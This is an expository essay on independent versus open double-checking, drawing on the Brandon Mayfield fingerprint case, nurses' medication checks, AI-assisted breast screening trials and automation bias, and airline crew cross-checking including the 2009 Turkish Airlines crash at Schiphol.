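In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (2025), McMullan, Aryal and colleagues had 198 people work in pairs to identify misrouted trains. Independent checking was more accurate than collaborative checking. Collaborating partners may have swayed each other's judgement, but the experiment doesn't separate that effect from partners distracting each other or leaving the work to each other.

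The pull is easier to see in a real case, in which an automated fingerprint search turned up the wrong man and several experts agreed that he was the match. On 11 March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked other countries for help through Interpol. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General, traces what happened to one of those prints.

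The FBI ran the print through a computer system that searches millions of stored fingerprints for the most similar ones. The system returned 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An examiner compared the candidates with the Madrid print and concluded that Mayfield had left it. A second examiner verified the match, and a unit chief reviewed it and agreed. The FBI then put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance.

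On 13 April the FBI learned that the Spanish police laboratory had compared the prints and got a negative result. The FBI sent an examiner to Madrid to explain why the print was Mayfield's, instead of re-examining it. On 6 May it arrested him as a material witness, someone whose testimony a court may need. An outside expert appointed by the court reviewed the identification and agreed with the FBI on 19 May. The same day, the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield to home detention the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

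Four experts had now approved the same wrong match. This would be very unlikely if their errors were independent, and there are two plausible reasons why they weren't.

One is that the last three examiners were reviewing a match that the first had already declared. The FBI convened an international panel of fingerprint experts that June, and some of its members said that knowing the first examiner's conclusion had "tainted" the verification.

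The other is that the prints were unusually alike. Ten features that the examiners used to identify Mayfield also fitted Daoud. This is partly a product of the search. Suppose one stored print in a million is similar enough to the Madrid print to fool an expert. An examiner who compares the Madrid print with a single suspect's will almost never meet such a print, but a search of ten million prints will turn up about ten. Daoud's prints weren't in the database, so the list of candidates didn't include the correct match. An expert who had never heard of the FBI's conclusion might have made the same mistake.

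The case doesn't show how much each reason contributed. The Inspector General listed the similarity of the prints among the primary causes and discussed the independence of the verification under other potential sources of error.

Another primary cause was what the Inspector General called circular reasoning. Once the examiners had found about ten real similarities, they began to see more in the unclear parts of the Madrid print, because they were looking for features they had seen in Mayfield's. They even relied on details as small as single pores. They were looking very closely with an answer already in mind, which gave them more false similarities to count. Loafing was hardly the problem, and making them work harder would probably not have prevented the misidentification.

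The Spanish examiners presumably knew why they were looking at Mayfield's prints, and they still rejected the match. Knowing an earlier result evidently doesn't force people to agree with it. The examiners may have found it easier to disagree because they belonged to a different organisation and weren't checking a colleague's work.

The panel recommended fuller documentation and changes to the FBI's verification procedures. After an internal review of its operating procedures, documentation, verification and training, the laboratory had begun reforms by the time the Inspector General reported in March 2006.

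Hiding the first examiner's conclusion solves only part of the problem, because the second examiner still receives the candidate that the computer found. Having examiners record the features of the crime-scene print before they see any candidate would help more, because they couldn't then borrow features from the candidate. Several members of the panel thought the first examiner had gone wrong by running the search before completing an analysis of the Madrid print. A laboratory could also give the second examiner all 20 candidates without revealing which one the first had picked.

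### When an open check may be better

The usual objection to blinding is that comparing 20 candidates takes longer than comparing one. Suppose a blinded check takes ten minutes and catches 80 percent of the errors that the first person missed, while an open check takes six minutes and catches 50 percent. In an hour, a checker can make six blinded checks or ten open ones. If each item contains one missed error, she catches 4.8 errors with blinded checks and 5 with open ones. Blinding is better if she has time to check every item, but if she doesn't, it may be better to check more of them openly.

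Busy people may also do the second check without keeping the second checker blind to the first result. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review, cites observations in which hospital nurses carried out more than 90 percent of the required double checks, but only about 1 percent of the checks were fully independent.

Blinding also withholds information that the second checker could use. For example, the first operator may know that a technician replaced a sensor that morning, which could explain an odd reading. A colleague who doesn't know this could raise a false alarm. In Cymek's open experiment, the second inspectors made far fewer false alarms than people working alone. They had seen 27 correctly marked targets, which may have taught them what a target looked like. For this reason, Cymek suggests using open checks to train new inspectors, with a partner who is fairly good but not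 perfect, so that the trainees also learn that their own check matters.

Some checks have to be open because they take place before the action. Watson and Sides describe peer-checking, in which a worker and a colleague stand together and agree on the right action and the right component before the worker acts. The colleague has to know what the worker intends. An independent check an hour later might be better at revealing a mistake, but by then the mistake may already have caused an explosion. However, a junior colleague may be reluctant to object, and Watson and Sides found that two-person checks at the nuclear site had become superficial and routine.

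A team can often have both an independent check and a discussion. The second checker gets the facts about the sensor without the first operator's verdict, writes down her own answer, and only then sees his. Both are accountable because anyone can compare the two answers, and if one of them has missed an explanation, the other can still raise it before they decide.

When the second checker has to know the first result, the check can still be designed to make a careless signature harder. In *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, the safety consultancy Human Reliability describes its work on how a chemical plant loads its reactors. It recommends that checkers write down a value, such as the pressure, instead of just initialing. It also moved one second check from the end of the process to the middle, so that the checker would know someone else would look at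 the work afterwards.

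## Double checking computer-aided decisions in medicine

Breast screening uses second checkers on a much larger scale than any control-room experiment. European guidelines recommend that two people read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), but a shortage of radiologists makes it hard to keep the second reader, and hospitals are adding AI. Hospitals also ask nurses to double-check many medicines before giving them. Both practices offer evidence on whether a second person catches a computer's mistakes, but the best-known AI trial in screening instead tested whether a computer can do part of the second person's job.

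### Two readers and a way to settle disagreements

In double reading, two people each decide whether to recall a woman for more tests. Some programmes blind the second reader to the first reader's opinion, but others do not. At the sites in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, for example, second readers could look up the first opinion.

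When the readers disagree, some programmes use arbitration, in which another reader or a small group makes the final decision. Others hold a consensus meeting, where two or more readers discuss the scan and decide together. Some programmes review only the disagreements, while others also review scans that both readers wanted to recall. Either reader can flag a scan, but this review can overrule them. A scan that neither reader flags does not normally reach this review.

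Double reading helps even without a computer. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screening examinations. Adding a blinded second reader raised the number of cancers found from 616 to 698. It also raised the number of false alarms from 2,312 to 2,842, which is between six and seven more false alarms for each extra cancer found.

An arbitration panel can remove many false alarms. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports that in a Danish screening programme, first readers found 63.7 percent of cancers, while two readers with arbitration found 73.9 percent. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, stayed at about 98 percent. If two readers each found 63.7 percent of cancers and missed cancers independently, together they would have found 87 percent. The real pairs found fewer partly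 because some cancers were hard for anyone to see at the time of the scan, and probably also because arbitrators dismissed some correct alarms.

### Where the AI comes in

A screening programme can add AI to this process in several ways.

| Arrangement | People who read each scan before any panel | Who sees the AI's output |
|---|---|---|
| AI supports both readers | Two | Both readers and the panel |
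| AI supports one reader | Two | One reader, and perhaps the panel |
| AI replaces one reader | One | The panel, and sometimes the remaining reader |
| AI acts as a third reader | Two | Only the panel |
| AI sorts the scans | One or two, depending on the AI's risk score | Depends on the programme |

The first arrangement is most like a pilot and co-pilot who both see the same false message. If the AI marks nothing on a scan that contains a cancer, the lack of marks may reassure both readers. The second and fourth arrangements keep at least one human opinion independent of the AI. When AI replaces a reader, only one person can notice a cancer that the AI misses.

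### One reader with wrong advice

*Automation bias in mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured how far wrong suggestions can mislead a reader working alone. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks, and were shown a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right only 19.8 percent of the time, and very experienced ones 45.5 percent.

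*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) cites this experiment as showing that readers followed wrong suggestions in 20 to 45 percent of cases. Those figures appear to be the shares of cases that readers got right, which would mean that readers erred considerably more often than the paper reports.

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. A wrong rating doesn't always mean a missed cancer, though, and radiologists may be more careful with real patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single or limited studies and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

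A newer experiment, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, used actual cancers. It tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI, then again with it six weeks later. On the cancers the AI missed, the median share the readers found fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

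Their eye movements changed much less. On these cancers, the readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. Like the students who inspected circuit boards alongside a robot, they seem to have kept looking but noticed less.

Wrong marks harmed accuracy less than missing ones. Of the healthy scans that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 21 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. They may have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would also explain part of the fall in sensitivity. The AI round always came second, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of having seen the scans before.

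### Would a second reader catch the mistake?

The NHS readers' results allow a rough estimate of what a second reader would add. Suppose two such readers miss cancers independently of each other. Among the cancers that the AI misses, the share that gets past both of them would be:

- 0.29 × 0.29, or about 8 percent, if neither sees the AI's output
- 0.61 × 0.29, or about 18 percent, if only one sees it
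- 0.61 × 0.61, or about 37 percent, if both see it

A second reader who sees the AI's output would therefore still catch some of its mistakes, but would be a much weaker safeguard than one who doesn't see it. The real figures are probably worse in all three cases, because some cancers are hard for everyone to detect.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues came closer to testing this directly by running the whole process with and without AI. They used mammograms from 379 women with cancer and 379 healthy women. Two radiologists read each scan, the second without knowing the first's opinion, and a panel of two radiologists discussed every scan that either reader had flagged. Six weeks later they repeated the process, this time letting both readers and the panel see the AI's score and marks.

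| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged by at least one reader | 318 of 379 | 295 of 379 |
| Cancers recalled after discussion | 307 of 379 | 284 of 379 |
| Healthy women recalled | 124 of 379 | 53 of 379 |

With AI, the team missed 39 cancers that it had found before and found 16 that it had previously missed, a net loss of 23. All of the net loss came before the panel discussed any cases. The panel rejected 11 flagged cancers in each round, so it didn't add to the loss, but it couldn't catch a cancer that neither reader had flagged.

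Having a second reader doesn't seem to have reduced the loss much either. Judging by the figures for individual readers, the first reader flagged 24 fewer cancers with AI and the second 28 fewer. The pair together flagged 23 fewer. If each had usually kept the cancers that the other dropped, the pair's loss would have been much smaller.

False recalls fell by more than half with AI, so the study doesn't show that AI makes double reading worse overall. Half of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening, and without AI the readers recalled far more healthy women than they would have in practice. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had set the AI to match the caution of ordinary screening, and it may have moved the readers back towards that level. They distinguish this shift, which reduces false alarms but increases missed cancers, from overreliance, which adds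 errors of any kind. Both probably contributed to the results.

The AI influenced readers most on ambiguous scans. Nearly all the changes from "flag" to "don't flag" involved scans that the reader had originally put in the middle category of suspicion. A second opinion would be most useful on these scans, but both readers got the same hint from the AI.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested unblinded reading, in which the second reader sees the first reader's marks. The first reader was either a radiologist or an AI, and four second readers could accept, dismiss or add to the marks. Across both kinds of first reader, the second readers missed 32 of the 52 cancers that the first had missed, but only 13 of the 316 that the first had found.

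The second readers missed 12 percent of all the cancers. If their misses had been unrelated to the first reader's, they would have missed about six of those 52 cancers instead of 32. Seeing a scan without marks may have reassured them, or the same cancers may have been hard for everyone to spot. The study's design doesn't separate these explanations, because every second reader saw the first result.

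The study shows that readers treat a computer's opinion differently from a colleague's. After accounting for whether the first opinion was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI as when it came from a colleague. This was mainly because second readers were better at rejecting the AI's false alarms. They also corrected more first-reader errors when they knew who or what had made the first reading (19 percent, against 14 percent when they didn't know). But the 13 correct marks they dismissed were apparently all the AI's, so the scepticism that helped them reject its false alarms also led them to miss some cancers it had found.

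### Cancers that are hard for both the reader and the computer

Lorenzo Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo and Eugenio Alberdi, who study the reliability of systems that combine people and computers, developed probability models for this kind of problem. The basic idea is that a reader's chance of missing a cancer depends on what the computer did:

P(reader misses) = P(AI misses) × P(reader misses when AI misses) + P(AI finds) × P(reader misses when AI finds).

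If a reader and a computer both struggle with the same faint tumours, as they may, their average error rates make the pair look more reliable than it is. It is therefore important to work out the error rates separately for each kind of case.

This example uses 1,000 cancers, 800 easy to see and 200 hard to see, with made-up error rates. The last row adds a second reader who sees the same AI output and has the same error rates. It assumes that the two readers' misses are independent for a given type of cancer and AI output.

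| | 800 easy cancers | 200 hard cancers |
|---|---|---|
| AI misses | 5% | 50% |
| Reader misses when the AI marks the cancer | 5% | 20% |
| Reader misses when the AI marks nothing | 15% | 70% |
| Cancers that one reader misses | 44 | 90 |
| Cancers that both readers miss | 3 | 53 |

The AI marks 100 of the hard cancers, and the reader misses 20 of those. It doesn't mark the other 100, and the reader misses 70 of those. These 90 missed hard cancers and the 44 missed easy ones add up to 134. Using only the average rates across all 1,000 cancers would have given a prediction of 105.

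With a second reader, 56 of the 1,000 cancers are missed by both people. If their misses were independent, the number would be about 18 (0.134 × 0.134 × 1,000). Of the 56, 49 are hard-to-detect cancers that the AI had also missed.

Now suppose the second reader works without the AI and misses 10 percent of the easy cancers and 50 percent of the hard ones. Alone, he would miss 180 cancers, more than the 134 his colleague misses with the AI. Yet the pair now misses only 49 instead of 56, because when the AI fails to flag a cancer, it misleads only one of them.

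The advantage of hiding the AI from one reader is easily lost. If that reader misses 60 percent of the hard cancers without the AI, the pair misses 58, and letting both readers see the AI would have been slightly better. Whether to hide it therefore depends on how much it helps readers find the cancers it flags and how much more often it leads them to miss the ones it doesn't. A programme could measure both by having readers examine the same scans with and without AI.

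A panel faces the same limit. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye scans, points out that arbitration can correct an AI's errors only when the human readers don't share them. It recommends judging an AI partly by how well it complements its readers. A slightly less accurate AI that finds the tumours people overlook may be more useful than a more accurate one that makes the same mistakes they do.

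### When only the AI sees a cancer

An AI that reads scans independently can find cancers that both human readers miss, but this only helps if someone believes it. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI independently read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and every scan that any of them flagged went to a consensus discussion. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues compared what happened to the flagged scans.

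| Who flagged the scan | Scans flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 |

The panels recalled three times as many women flagged only by one radiologist as women flagged only by the AI, but found half as many cancers in the first group. Women flagged by both a radiologist and the AI were diagnosed with cancer about seven times as often as women flagged by two radiologists. The AI evidently detected signs of cancer that a second radiologist didn't.

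This looks like underreliance, but the panels may have been partly right. *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* (AuntMinnie) quotes the researchers' caveat that scans flagged only by AI may contain signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. If the panels had recalled more of these women, they would presumably have found cancer in a smaller share of the additional women than of those they did recall. Researchers need to follow the women who were not recalled to know how many cancers the panels dismissed.

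In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used old mammograms from 45,602 women at two NHS centres, with 39 months of follow-up, and replaced the second reader with an AI made by Google. Pairs of readers arbitrated the cases that needed it with the AI as second reader and, for comparison, those that needed it with the original two human readers.

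Before arbitration, the human reader and the AI had between them flagged 65.4 percent of the cancers, compared with 55.7 percent for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures fell to 49.2 and 48.0 percent, and the advantage of using AI shrank from about 70 cancers to about nine. The percentages are low because the total includes cancers that nobody diagnosed until long after the scan.

The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. In 28 of them, symptoms revealed the cancer before the next screening, and in another 52 the next screening found it. In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026), both Google employees, see this as a reason to work on readers' trust and on how well the AI explains its results.

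But trusting the AI more would not always have been justified. Experts had marked the true location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those 84 the AI had marked the wrong place. The arbitrators were right to reject those marks, even though the women did have cancer. Arbitration also cut the number of healthy women facing recall in the AI arrangement from about 5,300 to about 1,400.

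In a German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) kept both human readers, added AI as a third, and hid the AI's results until the consensus meeting. The AI added 861 scans to the 1,403 that the readers had flagged. The panels recalled 149 of those 861 women, or 17 percent, and ten had cancer. They recalled 49 percent of the women whom the readers had flagged and found 105 cancers. The AI therefore increased the number of cancers found by almost 10 percent, but it also gave the panels 61 percent more scans to review.

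In both Sweden and Germany, the two radiologists formed their opinions before seeing the AI's, so the lack of an AI warning couldn't reassure them. In Germany, the radiologists found all 13 cancers that the AI missed. Nobody knows how many of those they would have missed if they had seen the AI's low scores first.

How an organisation instructs the panel may also matter. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which the ordinary readers could not see the AI's output. If they decided against recall but the AI flagged the case, a panel of two or three senior readers looked again, with instructions to recall women even for subtle changes that might point to cancer. This arrangement gives the panel a reason to take a lone AI flag seriously without letting the AI influence the first two readers.

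### What the Swedish trial replaced

The strongest evidence for AI in breast screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to double reading without it. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for double reading, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups.

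Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), but the difference was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly range from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, which met the trial's target of ruling out an increase of more than 20 percent.

At least one radiologist read every scan, and the AI replaced only some of the second readings. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues on the first 80,000 women, describes the procedure. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans with scores of 1 to 9, 92 percent of the total. Two radiologists read the scans with a score of 10, and the second could see the first one's assessment, as was usual in that region. All readers knew the risk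 score. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists looked at the marks only after reading the scan without them.

The AI removed the second human reading for about nine in ten women. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, including those at consensus meetings, which was 44 percent fewer than the 83,231 in the other group.

Lång and colleagues expected the scores to influence the readers and designed the trial to take advantage of this. They hoped a low score would make a radiologist less likely to raise a false alarm and a high score would make her look harder. The total number of false alarms didn't rise, which they took as a sign that the AI wasn't causing harmful automation bias. But a radiologist who relies too much on the AI may also miss a cancer because its score is low, and those cancers come to light only later. In the final results,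 cancers diagnosed between screenings didn't become noticeably more common, which is reassuring about the system as a whole.

MASAI tested AI as a substitute for most second readings. It compared one radiologist with AI, plus a second radiologist for the riskiest scans, against two radiologists without AI. A trial of whether a second person catches the AI's mistakes would have to give AI to both groups, with one radiologist reading each scan in the first group and two in the second. MASAI didn't make that comparison, so its success isn't evidence that a second reader would add nothing to the AI.

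The earlier report suggests that a second reader would find few additional cancers in the low-risk scans, for a lot of extra work. Single readers found 36 cancers among 36,815 women with scores of 1 to 9. If a second reader had found 13 percent more, as in the study of 99,013 examinations, almost 37,000 more readings would have found about five more cancers. The gain could be smaller if the second reader also saw the low score, or larger if she didn't see it and it had misled the first reader.

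### Double-checking medicines

A nurse who double-checks a medicine has less to interpret than a radiologist. The patient's name, the drug, the dose and the time are either right or wrong, so whoever notices a mistake can usually prove it. Even so, the evidence that a second check prevents errors is weak.

One reason may be that hardly any double checks by nurses are fully independent. In a primed check, the second nurse already knows the answer, for example because her colleague holds up a syringe and asks her to confirm that it contains 5 millilitres.

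For a 2021 study of whether double checks prevent errors, Westbrook and colleagues had observers watch nurses give more than 5,000 doses to children in hospital. When the hospital required a double check, doses that received one were not significantly less likely to contain an error. When double checks were optional, errors were somewhat less common in the doses that nurses double-checked. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have decided for themselves that a check is worthwhile. Or the nurses who ask for optional checks may be more careful in general, which an observational study can't rule out.

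*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* gives a more favourable result. Staff double-checked 260 prescriptions, of which 11 had missed doses, and the study reports a 30 percent lower risk with double checking. At that rate, about 16 would have had missed doses without the check, so the apparent benefit is about five prescriptions. It also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double checks lead to fewer errors than single ones. Most studies in that review hadn't established whether the checks were independent, so they can't show whether an independent check would work better.

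Even people who know they should double-check may skip most of the steps. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted hazards, health workers who had to prepare and give an opioid typically carried out only one of the seven steps in a double check. The most common step was checking the dose, which just 48 percent did. Only 60 percent noticed that the name on the patient's wristband didn't match the electronic record. A second person would help here only if she compared the wristband with the record herself.

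Computers make the difference between independent and primed checks more important. Suppose a child weighs 12 kilograms, but someone enters the weight in pounds, as 26. For a drug that requires 10 milligrams per kilogram, the prescribing program calculates 260 milligrams instead of 120. One nurse prepares 260 milligrams, and another compares the syringe with the screen and confirms they match. Both nurses have followed the screen correctly, but the child still gets more than twice the right dose.

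If the second nurse recalculates the dose from the weight on the screen, she also gets 260. To catch the error, she needs a different source for the weight, such as the scales or a look at the child. This takes longer than comparing two numbers, so a hospital could reserve it for drugs where a wrong dose is most dangerous and drop some routine double checks to make time.

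## Do cross-checking procedures and crew training work on the flight deck?

The two nurses in the last example both trusted the weight on the screen. Airlines have spent decades writing procedures to stop two pilots from making the same kind of shared mistake, and they train pilots to correct each other, including their captains. The procedures catch errors, but they work less well when the junior pilot has to challenge the captain, or when both pilots misunderstand what the automation is doing.

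### How the two pilots divide the work

On each flight, the flying pilot controls the plane, directly or through the autopilot. The monitoring pilot tracks the plane's path, its systems and the flying pilot's actions. Captains and first officers usually swap these roles from one flight to the next. Dismukes and Berman (2010) note in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* that many airlines used to call the monitoring pilot the "pilot not flying" and changed the name to make clear that monitoring is a job.

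Most checklists use challenge and response. Before landing, for example, the monitoring pilot reads out "landing gear". The flying pilot looks at the three green lights that show the wheels are locked and answers "down, three green". The monitoring pilot checks the lights too. When one pilot types a new route into the flight computer, the other confirms it before it takes effect.

Pilots must also say certain things aloud at set moments, such as "one thousand feet to go" before the plane levels off. A pilot can notice when the other misses one of these callouts, whereas participants in the Berlin control-room experiments couldn't tell whether their partner had skipped a check.

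### One autopilot change, step by step

Shively, Lachter and colleagues describe a routine called "verbalize, verify, monitor" in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*. Suppose the flying pilot wants the autopilot to descend at a fixed rate.

1. The flying pilot says which mode he is about to select.
2. The monitoring pilot checks that this fits the plan and the controller's instructions, and agrees or objects.
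3. The flying pilot presses the button.
4. The pilots read the mode display, a row of short labels that shows what the autopilot and the automatic throttle are now doing, and one of them says the new mode aloud.
5. Both watch whether the plane does what they expected.

The fourth step is the one that checks the automation as well as the pilot. It can reveal that the system has gone into a mode he didn't want, but only if he reads the label instead of repeating the name of the button, and at least one pilot knows what the label should say.

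### What crew training adds

These routines are of little use if a first officer sees a mistake and keeps quiet. Crew resource management (CRM) trains airline crews to communicate, monitor one another and speak up. It grew out of accidents in the 1970s in which working planes crashed because of how their crews behaved. Shively and colleagues mention one crew that ran out of fuel and another that was distracted by a faulty landing-gear light.

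Pilots didn't much like the early courses, which borrowed from business schools and included sessions on personality and leadership style. Airlines later moved towards practising specific behaviours in simulators. Current training is based on the assumption that everybody makes errors, so pointing one out is less of an accusation.

CRM also teaches pilots to persist when a colleague ignores them. A first officer who thinks the plane is too slow might first ask about the speed, then say "we're ten knots slow", then call for a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away). If the captain still doesn't respond, the first officer may have to take the controls.

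It is hard to show that this training prevents accidents. Attitudes are easiest to measure, and they improve after a first course. But the US Federal Aviation Administration has warned, based on its own research and NASA's, that the improvement tends to disappear without repeated training.

In *The Effects of Automation and Task Difficulty on Crew Coordination* (Thornton, 1992), 24 two-person crews flew a simulator with and without an autopilot. Crews that observers rated as better coordinated also performed better, though flying well may have left them more time to coordinate. The autopilot reduced the crews' workload but improved only one of three measures of flying, and in difficult conditions crews solved problems less well with it than without it.

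The evidence on safety is the weakest. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, reviewed 169 accidents at major American airlines between 1983 and 1995 and found about 15 in which the pilots hadn't properly used CRM principles. These cases show that poor teamwork contributes to crashes, but not how many crashes the training has prevented. Accidents are so rare that an airline could improve its training a lot without any visible change in its accident record.

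### What pilots catch on ordinary flights

Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the spare cockpit seat on 60 ordinary flights and noted every departure from procedure, however small. He counted 899, or about 15 per flight, which was probably well under 1 percent of the opportunities to deviate. In a sample of 31 of the flights, 89 percent of the deviations had no noticeable effect except to weaken a safeguard.

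But only 18 percent of the deviations were caught. The other pilot caught 63 percent of those, or about one in nine of all deviations. The pilot who had made the mistake or people outside the cockpit, such as air traffic controllers, caught the rest.

| What went wrong | Times seen | Times caught |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 |
| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 25 |
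| Equipment or controls set wrongly | 62 | 32 |
| Callouts late or missing | 211 | 12 |
| Required verifications left out | 113 | 1 |

Crews were fairly likely to notice errors in operating the plane, especially on the autopilot panel, but hardly anyone remarked on a missed check. This is understandable, since most missed checks do no harm and a pilot who mentions every one will be unpleasant to fly with. As a result, a pilot can gradually stop making a check without hearing any complaint.

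Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots missed the "one thousand feet to go" callout about a third of the time, often speaking only after an automatic chime had sounded. The callout is supposed to be independent of the chime. If somebody has set the wrong altitude, the chime may not sound when it should, and a pilot who waits for it makes an omission error.

The 18 percent isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that a second pilot will catch a dangerous mistake, because Berman deliberately recorded trivial deviations and nobody was there to check his counts. Dismukes and Berman cite an earlier study of airline flights in which crews caught 36 percent of errors, and a simulator study in which they detected and dealt with 63 percent.

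Some of the catches were important. On one takeoff, a confusing power reading distracted the captain, who was monitoring, and he did not make the callout telling the first officer to lift the nose. The first officer noticed the speed, made the callout himself and took off.

Rank seems to matter. Monitoring captains caught 27.9 percent of first officers' deviations, while monitoring first officers caught only 12.1 percent of captains'. Deference is the obvious explanation, but first officers may also have noticed fewer deviations. Berman couldn't observe which deviations they noticed but chose not to mention.

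Firm rules didn't remove the problem. On 11 flights, the plane wasn't properly set up for landing by the required height, for example because it was flying too fast. Two crews fixed this before the final checkpoint. The other nine should have abandoned the landing and gone around, but only one did. The eight that continued all had the plane properly set up before landing, though one managed this only at 200 feet.

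### What gets past both pilots before a crash

The most widely quoted figures on failed monitoring come from *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions were a cause or a contributing factor. In 31 of them, at least one crew member failed to notice or challenge someone else's error. There were 70 such failures, and in 53 of them the NTSB considered the missed or unchallenged error a cause of the accident.

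We can't tell from these figures how often monitoring works. Even if second pilots caught 99 of every 100 dangerous errors, nearly all the remaining crashes would involve an error the second pilot missed.

The figures are more useful for comparing different kinds of error. Crews failed to challenge 28 of 51 bad tactical decisions, such as continuing a poor approach, but only 11 of 73 procedural errors. Most of the unchallenged decisions were failures to act. Telling a captain that he should have given up on the landing by now is much harder than telling him that he has forgotten a switch, partly because there is no exact moment at which continuing becomes wrong.

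The captain was flying in more than 80 percent of the accidents, compared with about half of ordinary flights. This fits the idea that first officers are reluctant to challenge captains, but captains may also choose to fly when the weather is bad. The NTSB drew no conclusion from the difference, and it couldn't tell from the records whether the monitoring pilots missed the errors or noticed them and kept quiet.

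### Three pilots and one false height

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots.

The flight had more people checking for errors than usual. The first officer, who was new to the airline, was flying the plane under the captain's instruction. A safety pilot sat behind them, partly to warn them if they missed anything important. The safety pilot had 2,126 flying hours, according to SKYbrary's *B738, vicinity Amsterdam Netherlands, 2009*.

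The plane had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) explains that the left one gave a height of −8 feet without registering a fault. The captain's display showed this false height, while the first officer's showed the correct one. The autopilot in use took its height from the right altimeter, but the automatic throttle used the left.

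The pilots had noticed the problem with the left altimeter but didn't know that the throttle depended on it, because their manuals and training didn't cover this. In a study for the Board, *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, Dekker (2009) suggests that they may have chosen the right-hand autopilot to protect themselves from the fault.

Air traffic control had brought the plane in close to the runway and slightly too high, so it had to descend and slow down at the same time. As it began to descend, the false height triggered a throttle mode intended for the last moments before touchdown, and the engines went to idle. The mode display read "RETARD" instead of the usual "MCP SPD", which meant that the throttle was holding the speed the pilots had selected.

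The pilots wanted idle power at that point, and for about 70 seconds the plane did what they expected. The word "retard" also appears during some normal descents, so calling it out might not have alarmed anyone. Dekker thinks a pilot on his 17th flight in training was unlikely to know which label should have been there. The airline's manual required pilots to call out mode changes, but in practice they handled this in two different ways, and the airline didn't monitor it.

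The timeline in AeroSafety World (2010) shows the plane's speed falling below the selected 144 knots at 10:25:23, at 750 feet. Both pilots' displays showed the speed correctly, but the two pilots were still working through the landing checklist, and the safety pilot was passing messages between the captain and the cabin crew. Twenty-four seconds later, at 460 feet, the control column began to shake, a warning that the wings were about to lose lift.

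The first officer responded at once by pushing the control column and the throttle levers forward. Then the captain took over, which probably interrupted the first officer, and the automatic throttle pulled the levers back to idle. By the time the pilots pushed the levers fully forward, nine seconds after the warning began, the plane had stalled and was too low to recover. The captain's intervention may have made things worse, although we can't know whether the first officer would have recovered the plane alone.

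Deference to the captain may have contributed earlier. The checklist was unfinished at 1,000 feet, so the rules required a go-around in that visibility. Neither the first officer nor the safety pilot asked the captain why he was continuing. The Board thinks they trusted his judgement completely. Yet neither Dekker nor the Board found that teamwork had broken down, and the airline's CRM training was extensive. The captain was a popular instructor, and people may be as slow to question someone they like and respect as someone they fear.

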